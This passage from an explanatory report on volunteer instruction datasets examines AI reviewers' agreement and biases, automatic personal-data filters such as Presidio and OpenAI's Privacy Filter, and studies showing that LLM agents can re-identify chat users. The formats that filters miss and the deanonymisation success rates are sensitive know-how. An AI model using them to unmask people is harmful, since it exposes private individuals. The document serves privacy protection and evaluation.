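Models can also review responses, which is attractive for languages with very few volunteers because paid human judgment is expensive. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators an average of $25 an hour to compare pairs of responses and explain their choices. Each pair took 12 minutes and cost about $5.

Reported agreement between AI reviewers and people is often high, but it depends on what counts as agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. One AI reviewer matched at least one expert 83% of the time, but matched the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

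Raw agreement also includes lucky matches. Cohen's kappa corrects for them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two reviewers each choose the first response half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so 85% observed agreement gives a kappa of 0.70.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of expert-judged comparisons, they report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance agreement would have to be 71% to produce it. Their agreement figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa apparently includes them, which probably explains a good part of the gap.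 The AI reviewers may have been bad at recognising ties.

The models did much better where answers were objectively right or wrong. On JudgeBench, which covers subjects such as mathematics and coding, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.875. But weaker models fell to about 0.3, and Llama 3.3 70B dropped from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth. A project can't assume that an AI reviewer that does well on one leaderboard will do well on everything.

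Mikhailov and colleagues' results across seven languages are less encouraging. A quarter of the questions in their main English set came from Open Assistant. The best of their twelve AI reviewers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human verdict 68.8% of the time, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 66.0%. This comparison is a little unfair to Gemini because ties were so common on some criteria, making up 94.6% of safety judgments. On a measure that gives rare verdicts equal weight, Gemini scored 49.4%, and always giving the most common verdict scored 28.3%. Gemini clearly did better than guessing, but not nearly well enough to replace the annotators.

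### When the people disagree too

An AI reviewer can't agree closely with human raters who disagree with each other. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from chatbots. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how soothing the support was but 0.40 on how far it endorsed the user's view. Two AI reviewers had kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the experts' average. Averaging two ratings removes some of each person's quirks and makes the result easier to match, so these kappas don't show that the AI reviewers outperformed the experts on endorsement.

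In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average. When AI reviewers' ratings differ much from those of such a consistent group, the cause is probably error by the AI reviewers rather than disagreement among the people.

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), professional annotators labelling research questions in astronomy barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.17. Five models agreed with the annotators as well or slightly better, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.26. Two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with each other at 0.60 and gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items.

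Three models used in place of three volunteers are therefore likely to share mistakes, as similar human reviewers do. When Mikhailov and colleagues combined their AI reviewers by majority vote, no combination beat the best single model.

### Known biases of AI reviewers

When comparing two responses, some models tend to favour the one in a particular position, whether first or second. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no preference. Qwen also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, so repeating the question would not have revealed this bias. Swapping the order of the responses does, and a project can discard any verdict that changes. People may have this bias too. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the first response in about 60% of the pairs where they had a preference on quality, though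 the content of the responses could also explain this.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI reviewers favour longer responses. Ten of Mikhailov's twelve AI reviewers chose the longer response more often than people did. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that in 248 of 419 cases (59%) where GPT-4o disagreed with people about long answers, it chose a longer answer over the concise one they preferred. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of the 21 models they tested. Four of those models were also in Mikhailov's study, where at least two of them must have favoured length, so newer models can't be the only reason the results differ. The two studies also used different questions, instructions and measures.

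*Judging the Judges* (2026) ran a test that Aya's reviewers were never given. AI reviewers chose between an answer and a padded version of it, and then between a complete answer and one cut short. Three of the five models favoured padding, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. They also chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so they could detect missing content but still favoured padding. Claude slightly favoured the unpadded answer, at −0.12, and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. This test is better evidence than a correlation because it separates length from content.

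Reward models can also favor long answers or short ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several on school mathematics problems. One, built on the DeBERTa model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was long and 49.5% when it was short. Another, AllenAI-Llama-8B, picked it 56.2% of the time when it was long and 81.2% when it was short. Telling every AI reviewer to distrust long answers would therefore make some of them worse.

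AI reviewers may also favour text from related models. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve pairings of a reviewer with a model from the same family and found this bias in nine, especially for naturalness and overall quality. In a volunteer project, an OpenAI reviewer model could give its highest scores to replies that contributors had pasted from ChatGPT.

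## How personal details are found and removed

Open Assistant used written rules to keep personal details out of its dataset, and relied on volunteers to report any that got in. Donated chat logs contain far more personal details and can include a million conversations, so researchers who publish these logs depend mainly on software to find and remove them.

### Open Assistant's rules and flags

Kilcher and colleagues told volunteers that they were contributing to a public dataset. The guidelines for assistant replies banned personal information about other people unless it was already public. Volunteers writing as the assistant could ask for personal information, such as the user's country or occupation, only if it was relevant and couldn't identify the user. They also had to let the user refuse.

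The guidelines for prompts had no rule about personal details. They banned text that broke the law and encouraged questions about "real-life situations and needs". A volunteer who wanted help with a letter could therefore paste in the recipient's address without breaking a specific rule against it.

Reviewers could still tag the message, but the tag was hard to apply because it covered only details that weren't publicly available. If Marta Quill's phone number is in a directory, the tag doesn't fit, though she may not want the number in a training set. A reviewer would have to search for the number to find out whether it was public, and most reviewers probably guessed.

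Kilcher and colleagues do not mention any way for moderators to delete a phone number from a tagged message and keep the rest, so a good answer containing one private detail was either left unchanged or removed entirely.

Reviewers also had few chances to tag the follow-ups that volunteers wrote as the prompter, because the full form appeared for only about one in ten. If the software decided separately for each of three reviews whether to show the full form, there was a 27% chance that at least one reviewer saw it for a given follow-up. If none did, the follow-up was tagged only if someone added the tag without being asked.

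Kilcher and colleagues don't describe any automatic search for email addresses or phone numbers, though it would have been about as easy as their search for ChatGPT phrases. They also don't report how often reviewers used the personal-data tag. The released data includes reviewers' labels, so a cautious developer can leave out every message that any reviewer tagged.

### One message through an automatic filter

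Automatic filters usually combine several methods, because each one misses details that another can catch. Suppose somebody sends a chatbot this invented message:

> Please check my book club notes. Jane Austen was born in Steventon on 16 December 1775. Our host, Marta Quill, was born on 3 May 1961. Questions can go to marta.quill@example.org or 555-0142. The room booking is 731-4406.

A good filter would remove Quill's name, birth date, email address and phone number, but keep the booking number and everything about Austen.

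#### Patterns

The simplest method is to search for patterns, called regular expressions, that describe what a detail looks like. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) gives a typical pattern for email addresses. It matches a run of letters, digits and certain punctuation marks, an @ sign, another run, and a dot followed by two to five letters. This finds Quill's address but would miss "marta dot quill at example dot org". If her address ended in ".museum", a filter that deleted only the matching text would leave the last "m" behind.

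Phone numbers are harder to identify because many other things are also short strings of digits. A pattern of three digits, a hyphen and four digits matches Quill's number, but it also matches the room booking. The study that used the email pattern accepted phone numbers only if they began with a plus sign and a country code, which substantially reduced false positives. That rule would correctly ignore the booking, but it would also miss Quill's number. Missing some numbers was acceptable because the researchers were collecting examples and didn't need every one.

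Some filters add a validator, such as the arithmetic check that real credit card numbers pass. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) used patterns and validators for its first pass over 102,627 chatbot conversations that people shared through public links. A validator removes many false alarms, but it also makes the filter miss a card number with one mistyped digit, an error that may still be easy to correct.

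Patterns work badly as the only filter. *A Comparative Study of Light-Weight Language Models for PII Masking* (Acharya and Shrestha, 2025) tested a set of them on synthetic English text from AI4Privacy, a family of datasets for training and testing personal-data filters, and reported 23% precision and 13% recall. The text contained more than 20 kinds of detail, including names, so patterns for emails and card numbers could not find most of them. But the same patterns found 558 email addresses and 198 phone numbers that the dataset's own labels had missed. Patterns take almost no compute to run, so they are worth keeping even alongside a much better model.

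#### Names and dates

No pattern can describe every name, so filters use a name recogniser, a model that labels the people, places and organisations in a text. spaCy, a popular free one, may well find both "Jane Austen" and "Marta Quill", but it labels both simply as people. If the filter removes everyone, a history question about Austen loses its subject. A list of famous people would keep Austen's name in the text, but it would also keep the name of any private person who shares a name with someone on the list.

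Automatic filters also have trouble telling which dates are private. Presidio, Microsoft's free toolkit, combines patterns with a name recogniser, and its standard date recogniser flags every date. *SurrogateShield* (2026) found that Presidio's precision for birth dates was only 50.78% on 1,124 test queries. Even a recogniser that flagged only birth dates would still need to distinguish private ones from public ones, such as Jane Austen's.

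Serenari and Lee (2025), in *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services*, measured how often a request depends on the names in it. Three graduate students reviewed 866 real ChatGPT prompts that a commercial detector had flagged, and judged whether replacing each name would change the meaning or noticeably affect the answer. A majority judged that it would for 748 of the 1,195 names (63%). The share was 92% for names of cities and countries but 39% for names of people.

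The result for people means a filter could replace most of their names without spoiling the request. However, a name can be both necessary and private. Someone who asks how to address a letter to Dr Quill needs the title and surname in the answer, but Dr Quill may object to seeing them published.

#### Token classification and span decoding

A token classifier is a model that labels each token in a text using the words around it. With enough training examples, it can learn that "our host" usually introduces a private person and that somebody born in 1775 is probably a historical figure. Learning such distinctions is its main advantage over patterns and ordinary name recognisers.

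The labels also have to mark where each detail starts and stops. A common scheme labels a token as the beginning, inside or end of a detail, as a complete detail by itself, or as ordinary text. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented, and "inside" is left out because the name has only two tokens):

| Token | Beginning of a name | End of a name | Complete name | Ordinary text |
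|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Quill | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Span decoding compares only valid sequences of labels. Choosing the most likely label for each token separately would instead give a name that begins at "Marta" and never ends. In this simplified version, the decoder scores each sequence by multiplying its label probabilities. One name covering both tokens scores 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. "Marta" as a complete name followed by ordinary text scores 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, two separate names score 0.06, and no name at all scores 0.045. The filter therefore removes "Marta Quill". With slightly different probabilities, it would have removed the first name and left the surname.

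#### Placeholders and invented substitutes

The filter then replaces the details it finds. The simplest replacement is a placeholder such as PERSON or EMAIL, which makes it obvious that something is missing. A conversation can be hard to follow if three different people all become PERSON, but numbering the placeholders fixes that. A model trained on many placeholders may also start writing them in its own answers.

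A filter can instead replace each personal detail with an invented one of the same kind, so that Marta Quill becomes, say, Helen Marsh. The text stays natural, and any real name the filter missed is harder to pick out among the fake ones. But the filter must use the same substitute throughout the conversation, and an invented phone number may belong to a real person.

Substitutes also make a mistaken removal worse, because they can put a false fact into the training data where a placeholder would only make the example useless. Serenari and Lee give the example of a question about the population of Chicago that becomes one about Los Angeles. In the book club message, replacing Austen as well would make the text say that Helen Marsh was born in Steventon in 1775. Placeholders are probably the safer default for an instruction dataset.

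### How WildChat was filtered

For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for their conversations. Users had to accept an agreement on data collection and sharing, then confirm a second time, but they didn't need an account. The released version has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to the end of April 2024.

The researchers used Presidio to search the text for names, phone numbers, email addresses, credit card numbers, web addresses and other personal details, with spaCy recognising names and their own rules covering other details. They list ten languages that the filter covered, including English, Chinese and Russian, but the dataset has 68. Names in Turkish or Arabic may have had much less protection.

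Zhao and colleagues also recorded each user's IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection. They used it to look up the user's country and state, then replaced it with a hash, a code that doesn't show the address but is the same each time that address appears.

The paper's list of targets does not include passwords or the access keys that let one program use another. People accidentally paste these credentials into chatbots when they ask for help with code. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 public datasets on Hugging Face, the site where most open training data is published. Ayrey's company makes the scanner, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but a working key is easier to verify than most personal details because anyone can check whether it opens the account. The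 owner can also cancel a leaked key, but can't cancel a date of birth.

### What *Trust No Bot* found afterwards

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues checked WildChat with a different tool, Microsoft's commercial Azure detector. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per hashed IP address, and left out very short ones and those with duplicate openings. The detector still found some kind of personal information in over 70% of them.

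The 70% figure is a poor estimate of how many conversations exposed someone. The detector's categories included organisations, dates and quantities, which often reveal nothing about anybody. It also counted the names of fictional characters. Names appeared in 89% of the conversations that involved story writing or role-play, and the researchers accept that a detector can't easily distinguish fictional characters from real people.

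Email addresses, street addresses and IP addresses were the rarest types found, but they are more worrying because when Mireshghallah and colleagues read them, almost all the detections were correct and many belonged to real people. One published example, with the details changed, is computer code whose header gives the programmer's name and work email. Names also appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Someone who wants a letter translated usually pastes in the whole letter, including the names of people who never agreed to share anything.

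The second detector also made many mistakes. For example, it labelled the code `object.id` as a web address. The researchers dropped its categories for passport numbers, national identity numbers and bank identification codes because they were so often wrong, although one flagged passport number was real. None of the strings it labelled as international bank account numbers were correct, but most were access keys for services such as Telegram, which WildChat's filter should have removed.

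Mireshghallah's team attributes the missed details to Presidio's reliance on rules, which miss unusual formats. That explains the email addresses better than the names, since WildChat used spaCy's trained recogniser for names. The study couldn't measure how much both tools missed, and it covers only English, where such tools tend to work best. The team told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples before publishing. It also found revealing topics, such as drug use, which none of these tools are designed to catch.

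### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a token classifier that anyone can download, adapt and use commercially. It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a project can filter private text without sending it to another company.

OpenAI (2026) describes in the model card how it built the filter. Developers first trained a small language model to predict the next token. They then replaced its output layer, so that it gives probabilities for privacy labels instead of words, and let it use the text on both sides of each token. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one token. After more training on labelled public and synthetic text, it can recognise eight categories:

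| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Private person | Names of private people, and usernames that identify them |
| Private address | Places associated with a private person |
| Private email | Addresses that people use personally or that identify them |
| Private phone | Phone numbers of private people |
| Private URL | Web or IP addresses that identify a private person or are for a private audience |
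| Private date | Birth dates and other dates that identify a private person |
| Account number | Bank, credit card and other account numbers |
| Secret | Passwords, access keys and other credentials |

There are four positions for each category (beginning, inside, end and complete) plus ordinary text, which makes 33 possible labels per token.

Under these definitions, the filter should remove Quill's name and keep Austen's. It doesn't always make such distinctions correctly. In the example OpenAI chose for its announcement, the filter correctly removes two names, an email address and a phone number from a work message, but it also removes a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anybody.

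#### Adjusting the balance

Users can change how the decoder scores sequences of labels. Suppose the book club message later mentions "Quill" alone, and the classifier gives 0.4 to a complete name and 0.6 to ordinary text. The decoder would leave the word in. If a user doubled the score for starting a personal detail, the name label would score 0.8 and the filter would remove the word. The same setting would also make the filter remove more ordinary words by mistake, such as "quill" in a message about pens.

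These adjustments change how readily the filter removes text, but not its definition of personal data. To protect the names of minor public figures, for instance, a project would have to train the model further on its own examples.

#### The benchmark score

OpenAI reports 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on PII-Masking-300k, an AI4Privacy benchmark of synthetic text in six languages. Those figures count tokens, so a filter that removes "Marta" and leaves "Quill" gets half the credit. Scoring whole details is stricter. A common summary is F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

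F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

By this measure Privacy Filter scores 96.0% on tokens and 92.6% on whole details.

After using rules to correct some of the benchmark's labels, OpenAI used another of its models, GPT-5.4, to check details that Privacy Filter had flagged but the benchmark hadn't labelled. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as real omissions, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 that they checked. Excluding the omissions raised precision to 96.79%. The correction looks justified, but it could find only omissions that Privacy Filter had flagged, so a name that was neither labelled nor flagged still doesn't count as a miss.

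#### How much it depends on context

OpenAI also tested the filter on simple invented sentences in English. Some contained only the detail, while others had a clue such as "this is my home landline number" before or after it. Recall depended heavily on the clue:

| Category | Detail alone | Clue first | Clue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 96.2% | 100% | 97.4% |
| Person | 88.5% | 99.4% | 95.5% |
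| Phone | 31.8% | 91.9% | 57.4% |
| Date | 22.0% | 89.4% | 49.6% |
| Secret | 36.1% | 70.8% | 41.6% |
| Address | 21.4% | 41.4% | 36.8% |
| All eight categories | 58.4% | 86.3% | 70.5% |

Even a person couldn't be sure that a bare string of digits was a phone number, so missing one is forgivable. It is much worse to miss more than half of the addresses when they have been identified as addresses. Short chat messages often lack clues, so filters will probably do worse on them than on the benchmark.

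The filter is also less reliable when a personal detail is far from the clue that identifies it. In one test, where a user says that "marigold" will mean an account number and gives the number much later, recall fell as the distance grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data had too few examples like this. Also, each of the model's eight layers can use only 128 tokens on either side, so a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away can't affect the label.

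#### Other languages and awkward formats

The filter's recall on PII-Masking-300k ranged from 93.7% in Dutch to 96.9% in French. On new synthetic text in 13 other languages, it ranged from 80.1% in Hausa to 93.1% in Portuguese. In a third test, with a clue before each personal detail, the filter found 95.6% of the details in English but only 71.5% in Turkish and 71.9% in Arabic. A multilingual project like Aya would therefore need reviewers to check each language separately, including languages where reviewers are scarce.

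Unusual formatting caused other problems. These are some of OpenAI's results for details in deliberately awkward forms:

| Form of the detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces | 69.9% | 63.1% |
| Digits written as words | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Phonetic alphabet ("charlie oscar") | 27.3% | 69.4% |
| Broken across lines | 45.3% | 81.2% |
| "At" or "dot" instead of the symbol | 56.1% | 97.6% |

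Some of these groups had fewer than 200 examples, so small differences between them mean little. The filter did very well on disguised email addresses, which ordinary pattern matching misses. Its poor precision with the phonetic alphabet is understandable, since Charlie and Oscar are also names.

In a separate test on real code, the filter found 96.5% of the tokens in passwords and keys, with a precision of 74.7%. The filter would have been useful for WildChat, though developers would still need to check for harmless strings that look like keys.

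### How well filters do in other people's tests

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, independently tested the model without training it further. On 2,000 examples from AI4Privacy, its precision was 86.2% and its recall 84.9%, well below OpenAI's figures. Uppala counted a detail as found only if the filter marked its exact boundaries, and apparently didn't use OpenAI's corrected labels, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

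The study also compared F1 scores for Privacy Filter, Presidio, GPT-4o and GLiNER, a free model that looks for whatever kinds of detail the user names:

| Synthetic text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (AI4Privacy) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
| Customer support | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Financial | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | 0.576 |
| Medical questions | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | 0.702 |
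| Legal questions | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | 0.587 |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio in every comparison, so replacing Presidio would probably improve a pipeline like WildChat's. The very low medical and legal scores are partly due to a difference in definitions, because those two sets label only the details of the person asking the question. If someone asks about a sister's illness and gives her name, a filter that removes the name loses precision. Privacy Filter found 81.8% of the labelled details in the medical questions, but only 32.4% of what it flagged counted as correct. OpenAI found that training the model on a tenth of the medical set's training examples raised its token F1 from 54.5% to 96.2%, which suggests that it could learn the narrower definition quite easily.

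Uppala tested Privacy Filter on real text, using news stories and MultiCoNER, a collection of encyclopedic and other text in 12 languages. For people's names in MultiCoNER, the filter's F1 score was 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Farsi and 0.03 in Ukrainian. Uppala concludes that the filter fails for non-Latin scripts and advises against using it for them.

Privacy Filter may well be weak in Farsi and Ukrainian, but this test can't show how weak. Many people in encyclopedic text are public figures, whose names the filter is meant to keep, so the test would penalize it for keeping Jane Austen's name. The filter also scored just 0.07 in Portuguese, which uses the Latin alphabet and was its best language in OpenAI's multilingual synthetic test.

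*Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares Privacy Filter with a rival detector from Cisco. Hsu and Berlin, who wrote the paper and work for Cisco, set each detector to wrongly flag no more than 0.1% of 100,000 real WildChat conversations for any one category, then measured recall on two synthetic datasets. Privacy Filter found about 99% of email addresses in both. With the original labels, it found 95% of phone numbers in the first dataset and 87% in the second. The Cisco model found fewer phone numbers than Privacy Filter in the first dataset (80%) but more in the second.

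The study is most useful for showing how much recall depends on the labels. Hsu and Berlin relabelled their test data using written definitions that required some evidence of what each number was. In five AI4Privacy categories, 59% to 86% of the examples labelled in either version were labelled only in the original. One reminder to bring "your YV9022888!" was labelled in the dataset as containing a passport number. The Cisco model's recall for US Social Security numbers was 92% with the new labels and 24% with the old ones, though its output was identical. Recall figures therefore mean little without the label definitions, and companies that sell detectors can choose definitions that suit them.

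None of this measures how many private details a filter finds in real assistant conversations. Acharya and Shrestha came closer by running a small trained model in a live Discord channel, and they report that it did worse on informal messages than on its benchmark. Hsu and Berlin cite research on multi-turn chatbot conversations, which found that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag a lot of harmless text. Anyone planning to publish chat logs should label a sample of their own messages by hand before trusting a score measured on other data.

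### When few messages contain anything private

As with copied replies, a filter's flags are less reliable when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a project has 100,000 messages and 1% of them, or 1,000, contain personal details. Its filter has 98% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the clean messages. (All these numbers are assumptions.)

| | Contain personal details | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
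| Flagged | 980 | 990 | 1,970 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,010 | 98,030 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

About half of the filter's flags are wrong, even though it wrongly flags only 1% of messages without personal details. If only 0.1% of messages contained personal details, the filter would correctly flag 98 out of 100,000 messages and wrongly flag 999, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

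Benchmark text is full of personal details. Acharya and Shrestha counted almost 13 per example in their AI4Privacy training data. With so little clean text, a filter has few chances to raise a false alarm, so its precision looks far higher than it would on volunteers' everyday questions.

Stricter settings reduce false alarms but miss more personal details. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.1% of clean messages and its recall fell to 87%, false alarms would drop from 990 to 99, but the number of messages with personal details left in the dataset would rise from 20 to 130. That makes the stricter setting a poor choice for a public release.

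Deleting every message the filter flags would remove 1% of a project's clean messages, and some topics would lose more than others. A filter that mistakes authors for private people will mostly delete questions about books and history, and one that flags every date will delete even more questions about history.

Having people check the flags would avoid this. At 30 seconds each, 1,970 flags take about 16 hours, which a handful of moderators could manage in a weekend. Because 980 of the flagged messages contain private details, the project should choose moderators it trusts rather than accept anyone who signs up. Finding the 20 messages that the filter missed would take far longer, because moderators would have to read about 4,900 unflagged messages to find each one.

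## What still identifies people after filtering

A filter that caught every name, address and phone number would still leave in the facts people mention about their lives, and their habits of writing. Suppose one contributor submitted these prompts (the prompts and the town are invented):

- "I'm a vet and need a one-page handout on calming horses before dental work."
- "What is there to do in Wrennick on a wet Sunday besides the aquarium?"
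- "Two of my hives have gone quiet this spring. Should I open them up?"
- "Write a thank-you note to our receptionist, she's put up with alot. Ta muchly"

None of these contains a direct identifier. But if Wrennick has 20,000 people and ten vets, the job and the town narrow the search to ten people. If one resident in 100 keeps bees, there is a 91% chance that none of the other nine vets does. A stranger could probably get a name from the clinics' websites and a beekeeping newsletter. The spelling "alot" and the sign-off could then confirm a match with the vet's posts on a forum, though they wouldn't single anyone out by themselves.

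The number of people who fit a set of details is called k, and a text has k-anonymity if at least k people fit the details in it. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, estimate k by asking a language model what share of people have each trait and multiplying the shares. This estimate can be wrong when traits tend to occur together. If one vet in five keeps bees, for example, about three vets in Wrennick would fit. Li, Yu and Hirschberg accept that their method often puts k too low, since that errs on the side of caution. They worry more that the shares come from the model's memory and not from real population statistics.

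A reader of the four prompts could infer a trait (the writer is probably British), link the prompts to other text by the same person (the forum posts), or name the vet. Each needs separate evidence, because a model can guess someone's country without knowing who they are.

### How a user code joins the messages

The vet was easy to find only because the four prompts came from one person. Open Assistant's files link each person's messages, since every message carries a code that stays the same for its author's account. The code doesn't identify anyone by itself, but if one message identifies its author, the code connects that person to all the account's other messages. The files also record when each message was created, so hundreds of messages under one code show roughly when the author sleeps, and therefore their likely time zone.

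WildChat's hashed internet addresses work in a similar way, though less reliably, because people change addresses and households share them. A plain hash also protects the address poorly. There are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so a computer can hash them all and look for a match unless the publisher added a secret value before hashing.

Deleting the codes would make it harder to trace spam, planted messages or repeated mistakes to one account. It would also stop volunteers from having all their messages removed, because nobody could tell which messages were theirs.

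### Guessing traits from a chat history

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, May 2026) reports how much a model can guess about people from filtered chats. Paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories, 1.24 million messages in all. The researchers knew each donor's age bracket, gender and country, and used 1,057 donors in the test.

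A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, first removed every message in which users stated their own age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. It then wrote a short explanation and guessed each trait from the remaining messages, starting with the first 5% of a person's messages and adding 5% for each new guess.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. For Pakistan, the model was right 98% of the time when it guessed that country, but it recognised only 53% of the Pakistani donors, so F1 is 0.69. The overall scores average the groups' F1 scores, giving larger groups more weight:

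| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler classifier | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The impressive country score doesn't show that writing style identifies people. Brazilians mostly identified themselves by writing in Portuguese. The filter's instructions covered statements about the user, so a question about buses in Lagos could also pass. Zaman and Garimella write in their introduction that they removed named entities too, but the method they describe uses a name recogniser only to count disclosures, and only in English. Place names may well explain much of the score.

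Llama's gender guesses relied heavily on stereotypes. It correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and its explanations often cited technical questions as a sign that the donor was a man. It mistook many fluent English speakers in Nigeria and Pakistan for Americans or Britons, and it didn't correctly identify any of the 59 donors aged 45 or over. A wrong guess can still hurt someone if an advertiser or employer acts on it.

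For at least half of the donors whose country or gender the model eventually got right, the first 5% of their history was enough. The histories were long, so 5% of an average one is dozens of messages, more than the eleven that the average Open Assistant volunteer wrote.

### Matching a conversation to an earlier user

Some services pass people's prompts to a chatbot company without revealing who sent them. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether the company could still recognise its old customers. Its benchmark, PromptAnonBench, has 172,509 WildChat conversations from 25,357 users, whom the researchers told apart by hashed address and two browser details. It also has 3,989 conversations between 146 programmers and coding assistants, from a dataset called SWE-Chat.

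The team treated the most recent quarter of each dataset as anonymous and tried to match its conversations to users in the earlier part. An embedding model turned each conversation into 3,072 numbers, so that similar conversations had similar numbers. The simplest attack assigned each anonymous conversation to the user who wrote the most similar earlier conversation, or to no one if the match was too uncertain.

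The attacks recognised 50–75% of returning programmers and up to about 10% of returning WildChat users when the cut-off was set so that at most 10% of new users were falsely matched. Random guessing recognised no more than 5% and 1%, respectively. Matching worked less well when the known conversations were older, and having more of them did not reliably help.

These figures call for caution because there were only about 30 returning programmers, and a user counted as recognised if just one of their conversations matched. False matches can also outnumber real ones. Suppose 500 returning WildChat users and 5,000 new users switch to an anonymous service. At these rates, the company would recognise 50 of the returning users and mistake 500 of the new users for returning ones.

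The defences did little to stop the attacks:

| Defence | What it does | Usefulness of the text afterwards (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAnonymity's scrubber | Replaces identifiers with placeholders and removes emoji, odd capitals and catchphrases | About 4.8 (WildChat) |
| StyleRemix | Rewrites everything in a formal style | About 4.2 (WildChat) |
| PromptEmbad | Adds a message that misleads the embedding model about the topic | 5.0 (WildChat) |
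| DP-MLM | Replaces words at random, with a mathematical privacy guarantee | 1.6 (SWE-Chat) |

An AI reviewer gave the usefulness scores, so they are approximate. Even DP-MLM, which made the text unintelligible, left 40–50% of returning programmers recognisable. The first two defences change the wording but not the subject, so somebody who keeps asking about the same hives is still recognisable. PromptEmbad was the most effective at stopping the team from grouping conversations by author, but an attacker who knew about the extra message could delete it.

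### Putting a name to the text

Linking two conversations reveals a name only if one of them already contains it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent with web search to name people. They chose 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They then summarised the users' posts and removed names, usernames and links. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

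The researchers note that people who link their accounts openly are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. The Anthropic Interviewer dataset is a more realistic test. Anthropic removed some details from the transcripts before releasing this set of 1,250 interviews, in which an AI tool asked professionals how they use AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to published work, which in some cases identified the person. Lermen's agent proposed names for 11 of 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, and the team judged nine of the names correct.

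Scientists are unusually easy to identify because their published papers describe the work they discuss in the interviews. *AgentDoxx* (2026) covers all 1,250 interviews, including those with creative workers and other professionals, and reports 43 matches (3.4%). Nobody outside Anthropic can check these matches against a list of the participants, so the true rates could be lower, or higher if the agents missed people.

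The 3.4% rate applies to the tools of 2026 and could rise, because the published text stays the same while the agents improve.

### Prompts that people made up

None of these studies used prompts that volunteers had invented for a dataset. A chatbot user who asks about quiet hives probably keeps bees, but a volunteer might have made up the hives, the job and the town. Invented details make the volunteer much harder to identify. They could also lead a stranger to the wrong person, if a beekeeping vet with no connection to the project lives in Wrennick.

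Volunteers don't invent everything, though. Open Assistant encouraged prompts about real-life needs, and someone who writes 40 expert replies about bees is probably a beekeeper. Spelling, punctuation and favourite subjects also carry over between invented prompts. The results on linking should therefore apply to volunteers better than the results on naming, but only a test on volunteers' text could confirm this.

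Knowing which dataset a text came from can narrow the search for its writer. Someone trying to identify a Dolly writer has only about 5,000 Databricks employees to consider. Aya's Zulu and Sindhi sections had one writer each, so the language label links all the entries in each section to one person, as a user ID would.

An ordinary volunteer with eleven made-up messages is probably less likely to be identified than a WildChat user with eleven conversations. The most active volunteers are a greater concern because each has hundreds of messages under one code.

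### What people agreed to

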